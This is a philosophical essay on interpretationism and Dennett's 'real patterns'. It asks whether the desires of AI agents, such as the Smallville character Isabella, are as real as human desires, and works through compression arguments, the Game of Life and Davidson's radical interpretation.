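# Real patterns, interpretationism and whether human and AI desires are equally real

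## The claim that human and machine desires stand or fall together

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has a belief or desire if and only if supposing that it does explains the system's behaviour well. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed the best-known versions from about 1970 onward. Their definition does not mention brains, and now that computer programs hold conversations and carry out long tasks, philosophers ask whether some of them already meet it. The boldest answer is the parity claim that human and AI desires are equally real.

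In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated town they built, Smallville, with twenty-five inhabitants, each a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. They gave one inhabitant, a café worker named Isabella Rodriguez, the intent to hold a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. The only other thing they specified was that a regular customer, Maria, had a crush on another resident, Klaus. Over two days of game time, Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, gathered materials, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Twelve residents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five turned up on time.

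Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that on most theories of desire Isabella can want the party to happen. Without that goal, they argue, little would unify her many conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape. They overstate the record by saying that every resident was invited, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Park and colleagues are more reserved. In a footnote they call verbs like "invites" a shorthand, compare their agents to animated Disney characters, and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". The comparison is a little off, because an animator draws every gesture of a cartoon character, so the animator's wishes account for all of them, whereas nobody scripted Isabella's invitations.

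### Belief, desire and the three stances

People routinely explain one another's behavior by citing beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. In 1984 Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defined desire and belief in terms of each other. On his account, a person desires something if they are inclined to act in ways that would probably bring it about if their beliefs were true. A person believes something if they are inclined to act in ways that would probably satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true.

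Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, no single act shows what someone wants. When Isabella decorates the café, she could equally well want a good party and believe that decorations help, or want to please Maria and believe that Maria likes decorating. Only a longer run of behaviour (the invitations, the timing, what she does when Maria is away) begins to distinguish the two explanations.

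Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in a modest way when she foresees the effect of leaving a pot on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will pursue what it wants in light of what it believes. A chess player does this when she predicts that a chess program won't take the knight because it can see that it would then lose a rook.

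All three stances can be applied to Isabella. The electrical states of the servers running her determine everything she does, but nobody could predict a party from them. The design stance allows better predictions, because the researchers know the program. It stores each observation as an English sentence in a memory file, scores the sentences for recency, importance and relevance, and passes the highest-scoring ones to the language model, which writes a plan. From this, one can predict that there will be a plan for the 13th. With the intentional stance, one assumes that Isabella wants a party and knows who her friends are. This is a far quicker way to predict that the plan will include decorating the café and that she will ask a friend who walks in for help.

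Dennett held that anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. A lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is, but attributing that desire to it predicts nothing we did not already know, so it gives us no reason to say the lectern has desires. Where the stance reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, he counted the system as a believer in the fullest sense. He later put the point in terms of real patterns, which are regularities that let us describe what happens more briefly than by listing it item by item.

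According to interpretationism, having a belief or desire consists entirely in the success of such attributions. Lederman and Mahowald stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that it doesn't require a particular neuron or other inner counterpart for each desire, or consciousness or intelligence. Its main rival, representationalism, holds that a desire is an inner state with content and a causal role, so two systems could behave alike even if only one of them wanted anything. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Isabella meets even his standard, since a sentence stating her goal is stored in her memory and shapes what she does.

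### Networks, threads, personas and agents

If Isabella has a desire, it is not obvious what exactly has it. Answering that takes some vocabulary, and Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the technical terms in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the weights of the connections they came through, adds up the results and passes on a transformed total. An optimisation procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It produces a trained network by adjusting them over millions or billions of examples, each time in the direction that reduces a measure of error.

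A language model is a neural network trained on text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After this training, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it follows instructions unreliably. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

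The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection shaped human beings by how many descendants they left, but people do much else besides reproduce. Some people nonetheless conclude from this history that a language model only predicts the next word, and so cannot reason or want anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It also leaves out the later training.

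A conversation thread is one continuing exchange with a language model, with its own memory of what was said. A single set of weights can serve many threads at once. A persona is the character that the model presents, by default a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play various professionals and then questioned it about itself. In one exchange, they asked whether it was a large language model, and it answered that it was, and that it was also an engineer. When they steered it away from its default assistant character, it denied being a large language model.

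So a desire that appears in one thread may be missing from the next. In Smallville, for example, one model, GPT-3.5, produced the behavior of all twenty-five residents, including Sam, who is running for mayor, and Tom, who cannot stand him. "GPT-3.5 wants a Valentine's party" is therefore a poor interpretation of anything that happened there. "Isabella wants a party" is a much better one, where "Isabella" means the model together with her memory file and the program that connects them.

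The choice is less clear for ordinary chatbots. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that earlier philosophers, including David Chalmers, refused to treat the whole model as the thing with a mind because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. The paper's own candidate is the set of mechanisms within a model that generate its behaviour when it adopts a particular persona. On this view, two simultaneous threads with the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. The paper treats this as less serious than it looks, because it need not resemble one human being who believes both things at once.

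Unlike a chatbot, which replies and then waits, an agent with tools works in a loop. It makes a plan, acts through a code editor, web browser or file system, looks at the result and revises the plan. Isabella is an early and fairly simple example. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point to coding agents, which break an objective into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try again when something fails. An interpretationist will find it natural to credit such an agent with beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. These attributions become more useful for explaining and predicting the agent's behaviour as the task gets longer and the agent overcomes more obstacles.

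### The parity argument

With this in place, the parity claim can take the form of a short argument.

1. To have a desire is to be well interpreted as having it.
2. Some trained networks are as well interpreted as people are.
3. So the desires of those networks are as real as ours.

"Well interpreted" means that attributing the desire, together with suitable beliefs, predicts and makes sense of what the system does. These networks may have a memory and tools, as Isabella does.

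Premise 1 has to be stronger than it may look. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher William Child's distinction between a stronger thesis, that having a desire consists in being interpretable as having it, and a weaker one, that the two always go together. They need only the weaker thesis, because they ask only whether machines can have beliefs and desires at all. The parity claim needs the stronger one, because if interpretability and desire merely went together, a machine might have desires while something further, present only in people, made human desires more real.

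Child also distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having desires, from supplemented interpretationism, on which some background condition must also hold. Dennett in effect adds a condition when he rules out the lectern, but a machine can satisfy it. Someone who also required a living body or conscious experience would be giving up the claim that human and machine desires stand or fall together.

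Representationalists reject premise 1. They hold that behaviour is evidence of desire, sometimes excellent evidence, but that the desire itself is the inner state that produces the behaviour. A network could therefore behave exactly as a person does without having any desires.

People who accept premise 1 can still doubt premise 2, which compares networks with humans. Interpretationism sets a low bar for having desires. Lederman and Mahowald note that it is compatible with very simple creatures having them, and Dennett was willing, "going along with the gag", to grant a few to a thermostat. It is therefore easy to show that a network has some desires on this view, but this does little to establish parity with humans, which requires interpretation to work about as well for the network as it does for a human being.

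Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to belief and desire in language models, since a slight change in the wording of a prompt can change the behaviour a great deal. They add that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and that current agents begin each session without memory of the last. The agents in Smallville, a simulated town, did keep their memories, but they showed milder versions of the same problem. Of the seven residents who heard about the party but stayed away, three told Park and colleagues that they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go on the day. Tom knew what he meant to discuss with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, and she came to profess an interest in English literature that did not fit her character.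 Humans do all of these things too, but whether they do them as often has to be measured, and twelve invitations are too few to settle it.

The other worry is that machine behaviour is open to too many interpretations. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a language model's varied outputs all serve one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. On that reading, the party was only a means, and two days of preparations fit this goal about as well as they fit a desire for the party itself. Dennett allowed that rival interpretations could fit a single person equally well, but thought this hardly ever happens in practice with creatures as complex as human beings. Davidson's principle of charity narrows the options further by requiring an interpreter to find the other largely rational and largely right about their surroundings. It is unsettled how much either consideration helps with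 a network.

Other interpretations attribute no desires to AI systems at all. Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea that language models are cultural technologies like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written, and then raise a difficulty for it. This idea fits a chatbot's paragraph about Shakespeare better than it fits Isabella's two days of errands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that such models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If they are right that no model has such intentions, a defender of parity has to explain why it should be any easier for a model to have desires.

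The parity claim matters partly for moral reasons. Many philosophers and economists think that a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on such a theory some existing machines may already have welfare. But the parity claim has drawn most attention in the dispute over the dangers of AI. People who worry about advanced AI often fear that it will pursue goals that conflict with human ones. A common reply is that machines do not really want anything, so this fear takes a figure of speech literally.

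Defenders of parity say it is a double standard to require more evidence of desire from a machine than from a person. A man concludes that his colleague wants a promotion because that would explain what she does. If that is enough in her case, they argue, it is enough for a machine when attributing a desire to it explains its behaviour equally well, and anyone who requires more from the machine should say what further evidence the colleague has given. A representationalist, for example, can answer that both cases require the same kind of inner state, and may doubt that the machine has it. The charge holds against those who judge people by their behaviour and machines by something else.

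## What makes a desire a real pattern

If people and machines have to meet the same standard for having desires, that standard needs to be clear. "The attribution explains the behaviour well" is vague, since almost any story explains something. Dennett stated the idea most exactly in *Real Patterns* (1991), which argues against the assumption that beliefs and desires must either exist as solidly as viruses do or not exist at all.

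Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and in a ring it lies where there is no matter. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, is defined just as exactly. The two points are equally legitimate as abstract objects, but the centre of gravity helps people work out how things will move, while the lost sock centre is useless. Dennett thought it reasonable to call an abstract object real when it is useful in this way, and he thought beliefs and desires are useful enough to count. He claimed only that this intermediate view is quite possibly right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right in some simpler cases, the simplest of his examples being a set of printed dots.

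### Six frames and the bit map

Dennett printed six rectangles, which he called frames and labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and one program made all six. In every row it prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern bar code. The program also lets random noise spoil some of the dots. In frame D it spoiled hardly any, and the bars are crisp. In A and C a quarter of the dots are noise, but the bars are still visible. F has so much noise that no pattern is visible, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

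To decide whether bar code is really there in a given frame, Dennett imagines sending the frame to somebody else. The crude method is to send a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn. This takes one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per dot, or 900 bits in all, and works for any frame, however disorderly. If the frame has a pattern, a shorter message can describe it as ten rows of ninety dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, with a list of exceptions (dots 57, 88 and others). The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a random series as one that nothing shorter than the series itself can describe. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

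How much shorter the message gets depends on what it costs to list the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, there are nine exceptions, and naming them costs 90 bits. If 10% are wrong, there are 90 exceptions, and the list costs 900 bits, as much as the bit map, although anyone can see the bars. The fault lies in the method. Naming the dots one by one also records the order in which they come up, which nobody needs. When each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, the most efficient list takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average, where

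H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

is the binary entropy of the noise rate.

| Noise rate | Wrong dots | Bits if the list names each dot | Bits in the most efficient list | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

Someone who knew only the clumsy method would wrongly conclude that a frame with 10% noise has no pattern. That is why the rule needs the words "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

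The message also has to describe the bar code pattern itself. In English, that takes nearly sixty characters, or about 450 bits at eight bits each, which is more than the 170 bits the pattern saves in frame A. A shorter code could send four numbers (10 rows, 90 dots, 10 black, 10 white) in seven bits each, provided the receiver already knows what the numbers are for. With that code, the bar code description is shorter than the bit map up to a noise rate of about 40%. But it would be cheating to give the receiver the frames in advance and send just "F", because, as Dennett points out, a general system would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames. A sender with a hundred frames of bar code describes the pattern only once, so the length of that description matters less as the data grow.

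People seldom need an exact copy of the frame. They may only want to know that it is bar code with 25% noise, in which case A and C show the same pattern although their specks fall in different places, or they may ignore the specks altogether. We mostly treat desires in these looser ways. Suppose a drinks machine in an office records whether a woman takes coffee or tea on each of 900 mornings. If she takes coffee nine times out of ten, "she wants coffee in the morning" shortens the record from 900 bits to 422, plus the bits needed to encode the sentence. Relative to that desire, her tea mornings are noise, even if each had a cause, such as an upset stomach.

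A pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. Human eyes pick out edges, so the bars are easy to see. If someone cut the dots of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as one digit in base 16, most people would see a random string, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. Dennett also cites the finding that expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or other knowledge could therefore find patterns that we miss. Even the noise in frame F has a real pattern, though it isn't bar code. The noise came from a computer's pseudo-random generator, whose output only looks random, and anyone who had the generator could reproduce a long run of its output from a short description.

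### A chess player on a grid

Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, as an intermediate example between dots on paper and a mind. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. Time moves in ticks, and a cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off.

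Three cells in a horizontal row, all on with nothing else nearby, become a column at the next tick and a row again at the one after. The middle cell stays on because it has two neighbours on, and each end cell goes off because it has only one. The cells just above and below the middle come on because they touch all three. Another small shape, the glider, consists of five cells and reappears after four ticks one cell further down and to the right. The rule includes nothing about movement, and no cell ever moves, but people who play with the game soon talk about gliders that travel and "eaters" that destroy them. This vocabulary lets them predict a good deal without working through the cells, though these predictions can fail, for example when a stray piece of debris breaks a glider.

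In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of such parts, with streams of gliders as its memory tape. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing design containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see all of it, it would look like a hazy glow. A general-purpose computer can run a chess program, so we can imagine this one playing chess against itself.

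Suppose a pattern in the Game of Life plays chess. Someone who knows only the game's rule can predict everything the pattern will do by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realises that it plays chess, and knows which clusters of cells stand for which moves, can instead predict White's next move by working out the best one. This prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine in the middle of a game, but the method saves so much computation that the errors hardly matter. Dennett thinks people save at least as much every day when they predict what others will do. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, though nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals from there to his muscles.

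Attributing a desire to an agent can greatly shorten a record of its behavior without predicting exactly what it will do. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten legal moves. Suppose each position has thirty legal moves and the player always picks one of the three that make sense for someone who wants to win. Specifying one of thirty moves takes 4.9 bits and specifying one of three takes 1.6, so a record of forty moves shrinks from about 196 bits to 63.

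Similar patterns can come from very different processes. Dennett made the six frames by adding noise to a tidy pattern, and he made three more by nearly the reverse procedure. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five points across the width of the frame and thinned out in between. He then placed a window three dots high at random places on the frame, and each time the three dots took the colour of the majority. Many rounds of this produced bars with fairly sharp edges, though nobody had drawn the edges. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second sometimes fall a dot to one side, but "bar code" is a good short description of both. Dennett suspects that human beliefs and desires are like the second set, and that putting them into words makes them look more definite than the processes underneath. If he is right, the same desire could occur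 in two systems with very different insides, which Fodor would not accept because he thought desires required inner sentences.

A pattern in behaviour can also help explain why something happened. Dennett's example is a restaurant window sign that reads "Free Lunch". What the sign leads passers-by to believe affects how many come in much more than the colour of its lettering does, and the same sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. For Dennett, finding a regularity that one can test by changing one thing and watching another is already finding a cause. Readers who think of causes as pushes may find this account of causation inadequate.

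### Bets, rivals and horoscopes

Dennett uses two gamblers, Jones and Brown, to show how people can find different patterns in the same data. They bet on the colour of each new dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated and he allows for only 5% errors. If Jones's error rate is 25% and each bet is one unit at even odds, Jones makes half a unit per bet on average and Brown makes 0.9. But Brown's calculations take longer, and if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones makes more on average.

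Brown's exceptions take 258 bits per frame to encode and Jones's take 730, so Brown has the shorter message as long as his pattern takes no more than about 470 extra bits to state. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both men do better than chance. For him, the choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much time there is to calculate. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate.

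With this in hand he places himself among four other philosophers:

- Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour turns up again, with less noise, as a pattern of structures in the brain.
- Davidson held that the pattern in behaviour is enough, and that rival interpretations of a person differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do.
- Dennett, who calls his own view mild realism, agreed that the pattern is enough but thought that two equally good interpretations could disagree about what the person will do.
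- Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder.
- Paul Churchland held that there are no beliefs or desires, and that neuroscience will find a far better pattern to replace them.

Dennett answers Rorty by comparing folk psychology with astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns that they think they see in events, and their followers also encourage one another. If folk psychology succeeded only through mutual encouragement, it would differ from astrology only in popularity. But people have made money by selling astrological patterns, not by betting on them, whereas we all bet successfully on one another's beliefs and desires all day long. Against Churchland, Dennett grants that a complete description of the brain would predict more than folk psychology does. In the limit, though, that description would be a bit map of the person, too unwieldy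 for almost anyone to use.

The betting test also works for machines. A gambler who assumes that a chess program wants to win has to predict its moves much better than chance, and better than he would without that assumption. The second condition is harder to check, because it requires showing that assuming the goal improves his predictions in a way that a simpler description couldn't. Anyone who tries to measure goals runs into this problem.

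### Is the criterion too generous?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that Dennett's rule fails to exclude any pattern. On this view, any data set is the sum of whatever pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists use this when they find several patterns in measurements of the height of the sea. One is an ellipsoid, with the water about twenty kilometres farther from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. Another is a set of broad hills and valleys, with the sea some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity. A third puts the Pacific end of the Panama Canal about 0.2 metres above the Atlantic end, which they attribute to causes such as tides, currents and the density of the water. Each pattern is noise to someone studying another. McAllister concludes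 that if any pattern is real, all of them are, since something in the world must cause every component of the data.

This would make the parity claim true and worthless, because every desire that anyone could attribute to anything would be real, including the lectern's. But the argument overlooks the length of the description. Suppose someone describes the nearly clean frame D as horizontal stripes, alternating black and white rows, plus exceptions. The stripes match the bar code on exactly half of the 900 dots, so there are about 450 exceptions. Listing them takes about 900 bits, and stating the stripes adds more. The frame can be described this way, but the message is longer than the bit map.

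McAllister objects to cut-offs such as "no more than 10% noise" because they reflect our convenience. Requiring a description to be shorter than the bit map is less arbitrary. Any fixed code has too few short messages for most frames, so it can shorten fewer than one in 500 of all possible frames by ten bits or more. A saving of 170 bits, as in frame A, almost never happens by chance.

Another of his arguments is harder to answer. If a pattern has a genuine cause, suitable changes to everything else that affects the measurements will bury the pattern in noise, and some other pattern, which corresponds to no single cause, will give the shortest description. He concludes that compression is a poor guide to causes, which seems right. Frame F is an example, since the program that made it contains bar code that the frame does not show. But Dennett was asking what is in the data, and he took seriously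 the idea that an indiscernible pattern is a contradiction in terms. Similarly, an interpretationist will say that if a woman's wish for coffee would never show in anything she did, under any circumstances, she has no such wish. Many people will find that hard to believe, and their disagreement with interpretationism does not depend on how well compression tracks causes.

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter rule in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. In the definition that McAllister quotes, a real pattern must support predictions about new cases and encode some data more economically than the bit map. They measure economy by logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. They also require that no simpler real pattern does the same job. Suppose the woman at the drinks machine presses the top left button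 every morning without looking. Then "she presses the top left button" predicts the record just as well as a desire for coffee does and is simpler, so the desire doesn't count as a real pattern. To show that it does, one would have to see what she does when someone swaps the buttons or the machine breaks down.

McAllister replies that the definition was meant to help find out what the world contains, but relies on current physics to determine which predicting devices are possible. He also thinks it allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, for no good reason. If he is right about this, it is a serious fault in a theory of desire, because one person's behaviour on one afternoon usually reflects several desires.

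Requiring more kinds of evidence seems a better way to be strict. Ladyman warns in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading model, because the only way to find a glider is to look at cells. Scientists accept that something exists when it shows up through independent kinds of measurement, as atoms did in both chemistry and physics. By that standard, a desire should show in what someone says, what she does and what she gives up for it.

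Describing a chess player also differs from describing a frame. Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, accepts that data are compressible exactly when they contain a pattern, but argues that the way data scientists actually work undermines Dennett's further step of treating a simple high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour. The chess computer shows why one might doubt that step. "White will castle" is very short, but nobody could recover ten trillion cells from it. Adding the exceptions to a frame's description gave back every dot, whereas here the exceptions would be nearly everything. An interpretation scheme links the statement to the grid by settling which arrangements of cells count as which moves, and the comparison so far has left out the length of that scheme.

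Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, measures the length of the interpretive scheme. On his criterion, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. Suppose someone says that some drifting debris elsewhere on the grid is also playing chess. They can always defend this with a list that matches one arrangement of debris to the first move of a famous game, the next arrangement to the reply, and so on. But the list has to grow with every move, while the scheme for the real chess computer stays the same length however many games it plays.

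A scheme can be short when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else, according to an excerpt reprinted in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the opposite case with researchers who, as a warning to their colleagues, scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective.

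Millhouse's criterion fits the comparison between people and language models better than counting dots does. An interpreter of either starts with the same knowledge of English, so that knowledge doesn't put the model at a disadvantage. But the scheme for a chatbot has to specify which conversation thread and which persona has the desire, and if small changes in the wording of a question reverse what the system seems to want, the scheme needs a further clause for each wording. A scheme for a person needs such clauses too, for mood, company and drink. Nobody can write out the whole scheme for a person, so the comparison will stay rough. The exact length of a scheme also depends on the programming language, although switching between any two general-purpose languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount.

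### What "equally real" can mean

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), Wallace uses the same idea to explain how there can be water in a box that contains only molecules. A list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules, about 10²⁴ of them, would not include a fluid. But the theory of fluids predicts how the water will flow, which nobody could work out molecule by molecule, and for Wallace that is reason enough to say that the fluid exists. He then asks what the word "real" adds, since useless patterns also exist in the sense that we can define and talk about them, and a physicist who relied on fluids without calling them real would do the same physics.

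If "real" adds so little, then "human and AI desires are equally real" should be a definite claim about how well the attributions work. It could mean that one standard applies to both. Premise 1 of the parity argument implies at least this, since it makes being well interpreted the test for any desire, human or AI.

It could also mean that the desires are real to the same degree, which a common standard doesn't guarantee. Frames D, A and F are all compared with the bit map. At 1% noise, which is about how clean D looks, bar code saves 827 bits. It saves 170 in A and nothing in F. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar series by Millhouse, in which six increasingly noisy images of 65 kilobytes each compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. The same rule applies to A and D, but D is a better example of bar code. Likewise, applying the same standard to a person and a chatbot doesn't show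 that their desires are equally real.

One could reply that a pattern is either real or not, so any two patterns that can be described more efficiently than by a bit map are equally real. Dennett's Jones says something similar when Brown calls the complicated pattern "more real". But then a thermostat's desires, if it has any, are exactly as real as a person's. The more interesting claim is that some networks' desires are real to the same degree as people's, and it rests on premise 2, that some networks are as well interpreted as people are.

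Finally, two desires could be equally determinate, meaning that the facts single out each of them from its rivals equally well. Suppose someone maintains that the first bar in frame A is really eleven dots wide. Her pattern and bar code disagree about ten dots, one in each row. With 25% noise, there is about an 8% chance that her pattern fits at least as well as bar code. With 1% noise, the chance is about one in forty million. Noise therefore makes a pattern less determinate, but determinacy also depends on how many dots the rival patterns disagree about. If the frame were ten times as tall, with the same 25% noise, they would disagree about a hundred dots, and the chance would fall to about one in fifteen million.

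A woman's colleagues, who have known her for ten years, may attribute to her a desire that accounts for nine-tenths of what they have seen. A user who has exchanged ten messages with a chatbot may attribute to it a desire that accounts for the same proportion. But many more alternative desires would fit the user's evidence about as well. Longer acquaintance would normally rule these out, though Dennett thought that, even with a human being, two interpreters could go on predicting behavior equally well and never agree.

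## Davidson's radical interpretation, for people and for machines

In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker while knowing nothing of the speaker's language, beliefs or desires. Someone who wonders what a chatbot wants has an easier start, because they can read its replies. Davidson thought that two neighbours who both speak English also face the task of radical interpretation, but with more evidence.

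### A speaker, an interpreter and a rabbit

Suppose an interpreter hears a man call out an unfamiliar word as a rabbit runs past. She could guess what the word meant if she knew that he believed a rabbit was there and wanted to say so, and she could tell what he believed if she knew what the word meant, but she knows neither. She doesn't know what he wants either, and he might be cursing a pest or hoping for dinner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's description of a speaker's acceptance of a sentence as a "vector of two forces", what the words mean and what the speaker believes.

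Davidson thought interpretation could start from the sentences a speaker holds true, because an interpreter can often identify these before she knows what they mean, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas (2017) explain in their introduction to *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. For example, a foreigner in a Hungarian court can see that a witness stands by his statement without understanding it.

The interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. For German, the theory would include the line "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". People understand sentences they have never heard, so she has to derive all these lines from a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. This requirement also rules out lines that are true but don't give a sentence's meaning. For example, since snow is white and grass is green, it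 is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But an interpreter who derived that line by taking "Schnee" to mean grass would go wrong as soon as a German pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". Davidson concluded that nobody can interpret one sentence, or one belief, except along with many others, a view philosophers call holism.

To break the circle, the interpreter has to hold some assumptions fixed while she works out the rest. Davidson's principle of charity supplies two. Coherence is the assumption that the speaker reasons more or less logically, and correspondence is the assumption that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place. A slightly extended example from Davidson's mentor W. V. Quine illustrates both.

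1. A rabbit runs past and the man says "Gavagai!" In his place the interpreter would believe that a rabbit had run past, so she assumes that he believes it too (correspondence). With the belief filled in, she can guess that "Gavagai" is true when the speaker has a rabbit in view. She tries the word on him over the next few days, and he accepts it for rabbits and rejects it for goats.
2. She notices that he often puts "ip" in front of a sentence, and that he never accepts a sentence together with its "ip" version. If he avoids contradicting himself (coherence), "ip" probably means "not".
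3. At dusk he points at a grey stone and says "Gavagai!" Either the word covers rabbits and some stones, or he has made a mistake. In that light, she would have made it too. He walks up, kicks the stone and says "Ip gavagai". If the word covered stones, he would now be denying something that was still true, so she puts it down to a mistake.
4. Next morning he sets a snare on the rabbits' path. Given what he believes about rabbits, she concludes that he wants to catch one. Whether he wants to eat it or to protect his lettuces will come out when he has caught it.

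Charity therefore doesn't require the interpreter to find the speaker right about everything. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out that its two parts can conflict, and that an interpreter can sometimes treat a speaker as rational only by attributing false beliefs to him. Charity is also more than a courtesy, because Davidson held that when an interpreter cannot find enough consistency in a creature's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret.

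McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that this has an absurd consequence. If nobody could have beliefs without being largely right about the world, philosophers' old worry that we might all be wrong about it would never arise. Davidson accepted the consequence and called such general doubts unintelligible. Someone who agrees with McGinn can still use charity as a good method for finding out what people think. But interpretationism needs charity to be more than a method, because it holds that thinking something consists in fitting such an interpretation.

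### From sentences held true to sentences preferred true

So far, the method reveals desires only indirectly, through what the man does about rabbits. Davidson later looked for a single kind of evidence that would reveal belief, desire and meaning together. He had already pointed to the connection with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). In the version he published from 1980 onward, the interpreter starts from which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. Marcia Cavell, Davidson's widow, writes in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that he took desire to be the most basic attitude in interpretation. His theory builds on the decision theories of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey by adding an account of meaning.

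Jeffrey measured how much someone wants a sentence to be true by how welcome the news would be. "It will rain or it won't" is no news at all, so it gets the value 0. Suppose that on Monday a farmer gives "It will rain" the value 3 and "It won't rain" the value −1. If *p* is the probability she gives to rain, the two values, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at 0:

*p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 0

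This gives *p* = 1/4. By Thursday the values have changed to 1 and −3, and the same calculation gives *p* = 3/4. The gap between the values of rain and no rain is still four points, so she wants rain as much as before. News of rain would please her less only because she now expects it.

An interpreter can do this calculation without knowing that the sentence is about rain. She does need a rich set of the farmer's preferences among sentences, including compound ones, and she has to know which sentences are negations of which others. Davidson proposed to identify a logical connective such as "not both" first, from the pattern of preferences alone, because logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" in terms of it. The interpreter can then discover that the probability the farmer gives some sentence rose from 1/4 to 3/4 during a week when clouds gathered, which is a good clue to its meaning.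 The preferences don't fix the numbers exactly, but they help separate what a person wants from what she expects.

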